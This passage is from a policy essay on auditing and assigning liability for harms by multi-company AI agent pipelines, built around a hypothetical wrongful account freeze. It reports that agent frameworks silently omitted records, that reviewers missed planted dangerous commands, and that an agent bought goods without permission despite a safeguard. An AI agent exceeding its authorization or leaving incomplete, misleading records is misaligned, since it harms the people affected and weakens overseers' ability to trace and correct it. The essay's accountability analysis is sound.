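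Overconfidence could push the figure the other way. In a separate survey that the security company Token Security commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of organizations had AI agents running that they had not known about. A manager cannot say whether an unknown agent's actions are traceable. The 28% is reasonable evidence that tracing is often poor, but an insurer should not accept a company's own answer about whether it can trace its agents' actions.

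### Tracing a random sample

An insurer could instead ask for a sampling test. A reviewer from outside the team that runs the agents receives 300 filings drawn at random from the past three months. Using only stored records, and without help from the engineers, the reviewer tries to trace each filing to the legal person for whom the agents made it.

The tester should decide before the test what counts as success. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim about an agent can't be checked until it specifies the policy, the actions and dates covered, the records needed, who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our filings are traceable" fails that standard. A better claim would be that, for every freeze filed between July and September, signed grants and handoff records lead to a named company in an official register.

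If 1% of filings were untraceable, the chance that a random sample of 300 would contain none of them is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If the tester finds no failures in a sample of 300, Harbour can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At 900 filings a day, almost nine a day could still be untraceable. Six failures in the sample would give an estimated rate of 2%, or 18 filings a day. The 95% range would be about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 7 to 39 filings a day.

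A clean result is also weak evidence about unusual cases. If a backup matching service handles one filing in 100, the sample will contain about three of its filings. The tester should draw a separate sample from that service and from any other route that agents take only when something goes wrong.

The 300 filings should come from the court's list of receipts, because a sample from Collections' own log would miss any action that Collections never logged. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such gaps in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model asked for several actions at once, the surrounding software rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the records looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider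 could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Zhao recommends comparing records in both directions. The tester would also pick entries from Collections' log and look for the matching court receipts, which could expose filings that never happened.

Comparing a record with an independent copy reveals alterations more reliably than reading the record alone. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. The human reviewers, voting in groups of three, caught 37% of the altered copies. When Dai and colleagues compared records with a log kept outside the agent's software, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Harbour's tester therefore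 needs the vendors' copies of each handoff as well as Collections' own.

### Two invented lawsuits

Even a traceable filing may lack the evidence needed for a legal claim. Zhao suggests testing an audit method by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and checking whether auditors still reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" when the evidence is gone. Zhao has not run this test, but Harbour could adapt it into a mock lawsuit.

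One lawyer would argue for the woman with the frozen account and another for the companies. A third person would rule each legal element proved, disproved or undecidable. The first round would use the full record, the second would omit the handoffs, and the third would restore the handoffs but omit the company-level records. Each round needs new people because nobody can forget a document they have already read. To pass, the record must allow the person ruling to decide every element, whether or not the woman wins.

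Suppose the full record contains these facts from earlier sections: the approval screen showed no dates of birth, a Holdings employee had loosened the matching rule a week earlier, and Holdings had set the target of 900 filings.

In the first mock claim, the woman sues Collections and both vendors. With the full record, her vicarious claim based on the employee's approval fails because the employee was not careless. Her direct claim against Collections, however, is strong. Vendor A's copy of the handoff shows that its orchestrator was not at fault. The claim against vendor B depends on whether it was careless to offer such a loose rule, which the court can judge from the contract and vendor B's warnings.

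Next, the tester removes the grants and the messages between the agents. The claim against Collections survives because the filing carries its name and the image of its approval screen remains. The claims against the vendors fail on causation because nobody can tell whether the orchestrator garbled the date or the matching agent ignored it. That leaves only Collections, which cannot pay in full.

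With the handoff records restored and the company-level records removed, she can show where the error began but struggles to prove the relationships between the parties. The log lists the approver as "employee 27 of Collections", but a staffing agency might have employed that person. Without the contract, the court also cannot tell whether vendor B had promised a match reliable enough to justify freezing an account.

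In the second mock claim, the woman tries to hold Holdings liable. If state law allows negligence claims for purely financial losses, she can use the full record to argue that Holdings is vicariously liable for its own employee's careless change to the matching rule. She can also cite the targets and the nightly transfers to argue for piercing the corporate veil. The record supplies enough evidence for both arguments, though a judge might reject them on other grounds.

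Removing the handoffs weakens the claim about the rule much more than the piercing claim. Without them, the woman can't rule out that the orchestrator sent her date of birth by mistake, in which case a stricter rule would have picked her too. She therefore can't prove that the Holdings employee's change caused the freeze. The piercing claim depends mainly on bank statements and management records, which she still has.

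Without the company-level records, both arguments against Holdings fail. The change history contains a username but no employer, and nothing shows who set the target or where the money went. The agents' records may still get a perfect completeness score, because every chain leads to Collections.

| Claim | Records removed | Element that fails | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collections and vendors | None | A wrong by the employee, in the vicarious claim | No record can, because the employee was not careless |
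| Collections and vendors | Handoffs | Causation, against each vendor | Signed copies of each message, kept by both sender and receiver |
| Collections and vendors | Company-level | Relationship with the approver, and what vendor B had agreed to do | Payroll records, and a contract number in each agent record |
| Holdings | None | None for lack of evidence | No repair needed |
| Holdings | Handoffs | Causation, in the claim about the matching rule | The exact request the matching agent received, so that an expert can rerun it |
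| Holdings | Company-level | Control and injustice for piercing, and proof that a Holdings employee changed the rule | The employer and role of anyone who changes a setting, with dated targets and transfer ledgers |

The last repair is the hardest to arrange because Holdings would have many of those records and has the most to lose from them. An insurer could refuse to cover Collections unless Holdings promises in writing to keep the records.

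### Warning signs

Some problems, such as approvals made too quickly for real review, are visible without a mock lawsuit. The CFPB's *Complaint* (2014) against Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a debt-collection law firm in Georgia, alleged that one attorney had signed about 138,000 lawsuits in two years, or roughly 1,300 a week. The firm allegedly expected its attorneys to spend no more than a minute on each. Before the case ended in a consent order, the court ruled that attorneys must meaningfully review the facts, according to the CFPB. Harbour's employee would approve 4,500 filings in a five-day week, more than three times the Hanna attorney's alleged rate.

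Planting mistakes is a better test of a check than timing it, since some mistakes are easy to spot quickly. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, and each session included one clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for automated approval, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so the figures may not carry over to other workplaces. The decline is plausible, though, because software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

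Harbour's employee would pass 50 approvals in less than half an hour. Collections could add 20 false matches to a day's queue, leave the conflicting dates visible, and count how many the employee rejects. It would block all 20 from reaching the court.

Another bad sign is many agents sharing one identifier. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% of organizations use shared or generic accounts for agents and 31% let agents act under a human user's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 68% in the same survey, which the software company Aembit commissioned, could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from humans'. An auditor can look for one identifier active on two computers at once, or an employee's login approving filings at 3 a.m.

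Gaps at vendor boundaries are harder to see because each company's own records may look complete. Surapani and colleagues warn that an action can carry valid credentials at every step and still not be traceable to a task that a human authorized. This can happen when each organization checks only its own part of the chain. The auditor could choose ten handoffs and ask vendors A and B separately for their copies. If either vendor sends a summary instead of the original message, or needs weeks to find it, the record will probably fail in a lawsuit too.

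The easiest sign to miss is a chain that stops at a company without assets. A tester who traces all 300 filings to Collections would report no failures, yet Collections could not pay even one $180,000 claim. The tester should record the capital and insurance of the company at the end of each chain. If these would not cover a likely loss, the tester should trace the chain on to whoever sets that company's targets and receives its money.

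## Whether the law should require such records

Collections may be better off with a poor record, because good logs could be used against it. Suppose the woman with the frozen account would win her $180,000 with a probability of 0.8 if full logs existed, but only 0.2 if they didn't. A firm that could pay the whole sum would expect to lose:

With logs: 0.8 × $180,000 = $144,000

Without logs: 0.2 × $180,000 = $36,000

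Not logging saves the firm $108,000 in expectation. If courts presumed the worst about a firm without records, and this raised her chance of winning to 0.9, the firm's expected loss without logs would be $162,000. Logging would then save it $18,000, minus the cost of keeping the logs.

These odds are invented, and logs can also clear a firm. Suppose her chance falls to 0.1 when the logs clear the firm and otherwise stays at 0.8. The firm must decide whether to log before it knows which kind of case it will face. Without a presumption, logging would benefit the firm only if the logs cleared it in more than six cases out of seven. Vendor A might expect that of an orchestrator that copies details correctly, but a collector with 20-second approvals could not expect it.

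The presumption would also affect Collections less than it would a richer firm. Collections has only $20,000 of its own capital to lose, so the same change in the odds makes logging worth just $2,000 per lawsuit to it.

### Rules about records

The most direct remedy is to order firms to keep logs and an inventory of their agents. Supporters argue that nobody can control or investigate agents they don't know about. But a regulator has to find the firms that disobey. If it caught one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1.08 million to outweigh the $108,000 a firm saves in a single lawsuit by disobeying.

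Registration would make an agent's provider identify itself to a regulator before the agent starts work. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed this for consumer agents. His office's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, describes a registry of trusted agents that would let regulators quickly approve new services and act against abusive ones. A victim could use a register to find out which company to sue, but not to find out what its agent did.

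A presumption against firms without records can work without inspectors, because claimants discover the missing records during the lawsuit. The EU already has a similar presumption against defendants that withhold evidence, while US federal courts reserve their harshest sanctions for firms that meant to destroy it. To work well, a presumption needs a list of required records so that the court can tell what is missing. It should also apply only to the firm that should have kept the record, so if vendor B lost its copy of a handoff, the court should not presume anything against vendor A. A firm that lost its records in a fire should be able to rely on an outside copy.

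### Relying on existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, both take this position. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". The usual argument for this approach is that firms that must pay for harm have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, which regulators may not know.

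Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm supports part of this argument. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough for new situations. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Ohm's doubts about hacking law remain unresolved. The US law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. A prosecutor could argue that a firm was reckless if it disabled a model's safeguards and told the model to exploit software flaws. But the provision on reckless damage requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone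 being liable.

State consumer protection law may not fill the gap. Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that it would be a "stretch" to apply it to an internal test that did not directly affect consumers. These doubts mostly concern hacking. The woman has more law to rely on, since debt-collection law already imposes duties on Collections and California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the software's autonomy.

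Her larger problem is evidence, and existing law does little to make firms create it. A court could find that a careful collector keeps logs, even if few collectors do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care. To recover damages in negligence, though, she would have to show that the lack of logs caused her harm, as the lack of radios caused the loss of the barges. It did not cause the freeze unless someone would have read the logs in time to prevent it.

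Bessent's position is therefore a better argument for requiring records than against it, because lawsuits can keep companies careful only if victims have enough evidence to win the cases they should win.

### Strict liability still requires tracing

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Supporters point out that agents can do harm when nobody was obviously careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had built in a safeguard against such purchases, but it failed. A customer who had to prove negligence might lose, even though the agent did something it was not supposed to do.

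A claimant who doesn't have to prove fault still needs an audit trail to show who caused the harm. In the Harbour case, if developers were strictly liable for harm caused by their agents, the woman would still have to show whether the wrong name came from vendor B's agent or vendor A's. She would also have to rule out a typing mistake by a Collections employee, for which neither vendor would owe anything. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds the model's maker and the cloud provider to the list of firms that might share responsibility. With an openly available model, it may be even less clear which of them should pay.

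Making the deployer strictly liable would leave less to trace, since Collections' name is on the court papers. But Collections can pay only $70,000. A law could instead make every firm in the pipeline jointly and severally liable. That would help the woman, but vendor A might have to pay for vendor B's mistake and would then need the handoff records to recover the money from B.

Strict liability could weaken the incentive to keep records. A firm now has some reason to record its checks, because the records may prove that it was careful. If care no longer affected liability, the only useful records would be those showing who acted and what caused the loss, and a firm at fault would rather not have those.

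Haykel also considers immunity for firms that accept outside audits and disclose how they work, and no-fault schemes that compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. Immunity might make firms more open about their mistakes, but the woman could recover nothing from an immune firm. A no-fault fund would help her more. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. Claimants need not prove that a manufacturer was careless, but for many injuries they must prove that the vaccine was the cause. A similar levy on AI agents would make careful firms pay for careless ones unless it varied with the agents' record of causing harm.

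The table shows what each remedy would leave the woman to prove.

| Remedy | Fault | Who acted | What caused the loss | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing negligence law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any firm she proves careless, up to what it has |
| Mandatory logs | Yes, with better evidence | Yes, with better evidence | Yes, with better evidence | The same firms |
| Registration | Yes | Yes, but the register leads from an agent to its provider | Yes | The same firms |
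| Presumption against a firm without records | Only if the firm rebuts the presumption | The same, if the missing record would have shown it | The same, if the missing record would have shown it | The firm without the record, up to what it has |
| Strict liability for developers | No | Yes | Yes | The vendor whose agent caused the freeze |
| Strict liability for deployers | No | Very little | Yes | Collections, up to $70,000 |
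| No-fault fund | No | Only that an agent did it | Yes | The fund, up to its limit |

### Four American proposals

Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. It would give NIST a year to write standards for organizations that use agents. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous, machine-readable inventory of agents, according to Sabin's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) adds that organizations should verify who built and operates each agent without relying solely on the vendor's word.

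An inventory would be useful, since most organizations in one survey described earlier had found agents they didn't know about. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate than "tamper-proof". Federal contractors would have to meet the standards, but they would be voluntary for most firms, including Collections, which has no government contracts. Her lawyer could still cite the standards as evidence of what a careful firm does. Some of the bill's supporters, including the security company Palo Alto Networks, sell products that could help firms comply.

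The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), or AI AGENT Act, which Senator Warner introduced on 21 July, is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to admit the agents their users choose, so that the platforms could not steer users to their own agents. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that agent providers would have to register with the FTC and keep real-time records of what their agents do for each user.

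The June draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), has a strong rule on handoffs. An agent could not pass a user's authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties. At Harbour, this rule would have required a record of whether vendor A was allowed to bring in vendor B. The draft would also give NIST 180 days to identify standards for auditable records and for limited permissions that users can revoke. That deadline looks optimistic, since NIST outlined a possible project on agent identity in February 2026 and still has not finished a guide.

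The draft's duties would apply only to agents on platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so they would not cover a court's filing system. The draft would also give control of the records to the agent's user rather than to the woman. The user could ask to see them and could order the agent to delete them. That protects users' privacy, but if Collections were the user, it could delete the evidence against itself unless another law required it to keep the records. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the draft does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent exceeds its authority.

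Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The bill would amend the federal hacking law, 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Developers could face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

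This would ease the problem of intent, and it would make company records about warnings very important, such as OpenAI's records of its response to its alert on 27 June. The bill would not help the woman, because nobody hacked anything at Harbour, where the filing tool used a valid account.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the four proposals, it comes closest to helping someone who never dealt with any of the companies, but that person would still need to prove which agent caused the loss.

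None of these proposals had become law by October, and Trahan's was still a draft. The AI AGENT Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Sabin reported in September that AI bills had made little progress in Congress. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has chosen guidance over a statute. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that firms set limits on agents before deploying them, decide which actions need a human's approval, test and monitor agents, and give users the information and training they need. Following the framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

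The framework is broader than the American bills because it covers the design of human checks as well as security. It warns that people may trust automated systems too much, which fairly describes the approval step at Harbour. But a firm that profits from poor records can ignore it, and a victim cannot sue a firm just for failing to follow it. It would probably do the most good where large customers or insurers made following it a condition of doing business.

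### Cost, paperwork and escape

Small firms could reasonably object to the cost of mandatory records, especially audits and legal advice, because much of that cost is the same however little a firm does. If audits and advice cost $20,000 a year, a collector making 900 filings every day would pay about 6 cents per filing, while one making 20 a day would pay $2.74. Storage is less of a burden, since ten years of Harbour's text records would cost about $3,200.

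It would be better to base any exemption on what the agent can do than on the size of the firm. An exemption for small firms would probably cover Collections, which is small by most measures, and an owner could divide a large business into small ones, as Carlton allegedly did with his taxis. An agent that drafts reminder letters might need no special records, while one that freezes bank accounts would need all of them. This rule would also limit the loss of privacy from tracing everyone's agents. Vendors could reduce the burden further by building the required records into their products, so that customers would not have to design their own.

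Another objection is that firms would keep records for show. Warner's June draft illustrates the risk. It would allow the FTC to let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and a provider with a certificate from an approved private body would be presumed to have met its duties. That body could not earn most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but it could earn all of it from the industry as a whole.

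Rules that count documents would encourage paperwork that doesn't help courts, so any presumption about missing records should depend on whether the court can use the records to answer its question. If the question is whether an employee could have caught a mistake, a log of 900 approvals should count as missing if it omits what was on the screen. Regulators could also run checks that are harder to pass with paperwork, such as tracing filings from the court's own receipts or planting false matches.

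Firms might also move their agents into shell companies or abroad. A logging duty placed only on Collections would have little effect if Holdings could close Collections and start again under another name. Congress could place the duty on anyone who controls the agents' settings as well as on the company named in the filings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a 2025 bill that would require foreign developers to register before offering an AI system.

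The rules may be easier to enforce where an agent acts. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would let a platform refuse agents whose providers have not registered. A court's filing system could likewise refuse an agent that lacked signed grants or an outside copy of its log. Even if Holdings moved its servers to another country, it would still need an American court to freeze an American bank account.

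### Making firms insure their agents

Even a perfect log cannot get victims compensation from a company with no assets. Compulsory insurance, which many countries already have for cars, could. If the filing system accepted agents only with proof of insurance, Holdings could still put its agents in a shell company, but the shell would need a policy big enough to pay its victims.

The price of insurance would also give firms a reason to be careful. If Harbour's agents make one wrong freeze in every 900 filings, and each costs the victim $5,000, the expected loss is about $5.56 a filing, before the insurer adds its own costs. If a date-of-birth check costing $1 a filing prevented nine in ten of these errors, it would reduce the expected loss by $5. An insurer that could measure this reduction would charge much less to a firm that used the check. The insurer would need reliable records to do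 so, and could make them a condition of cover. Even a company with no assets of its own would then have a reason to keep them.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer generally pays the victim and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim still has to show that the car caused the accident, but doesn't have to work out which company's component failed. At Harbour, a similar rule would leave an insurer to trace responsibility and settle the dispute with the vendors. The insurer could afford experts and require access to the logs in advance.

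Carlton's taxis carried only the $10,000 of insurance that New York required. A fixed minimum for each company would cover less of the likely loss as the number of filings grew, so the required cover should grow with them. The law would also have to restrict exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and a policy with such an exclusion might not pay for an agent's mistake.

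A condition requiring good logs could backfire in the same way if the insurer could refuse to pay whenever Collections broke it. The woman would then lose her money because of missing records that she had no power to keep. The insurer should have to pay her first and then recover the money from Collections or its owner.

Insurers may not want this business until they have better data on how often agents go wrong. Legislators could start with the few actions that can seriously harm strangers, and cap each policy at an amount insurers would accept. If the cap were $100,000, insurance would leave $80,000 of the woman's loss uncovered. She could then turn to Collections' own capital, but she might still need the records that lead to Holdings.
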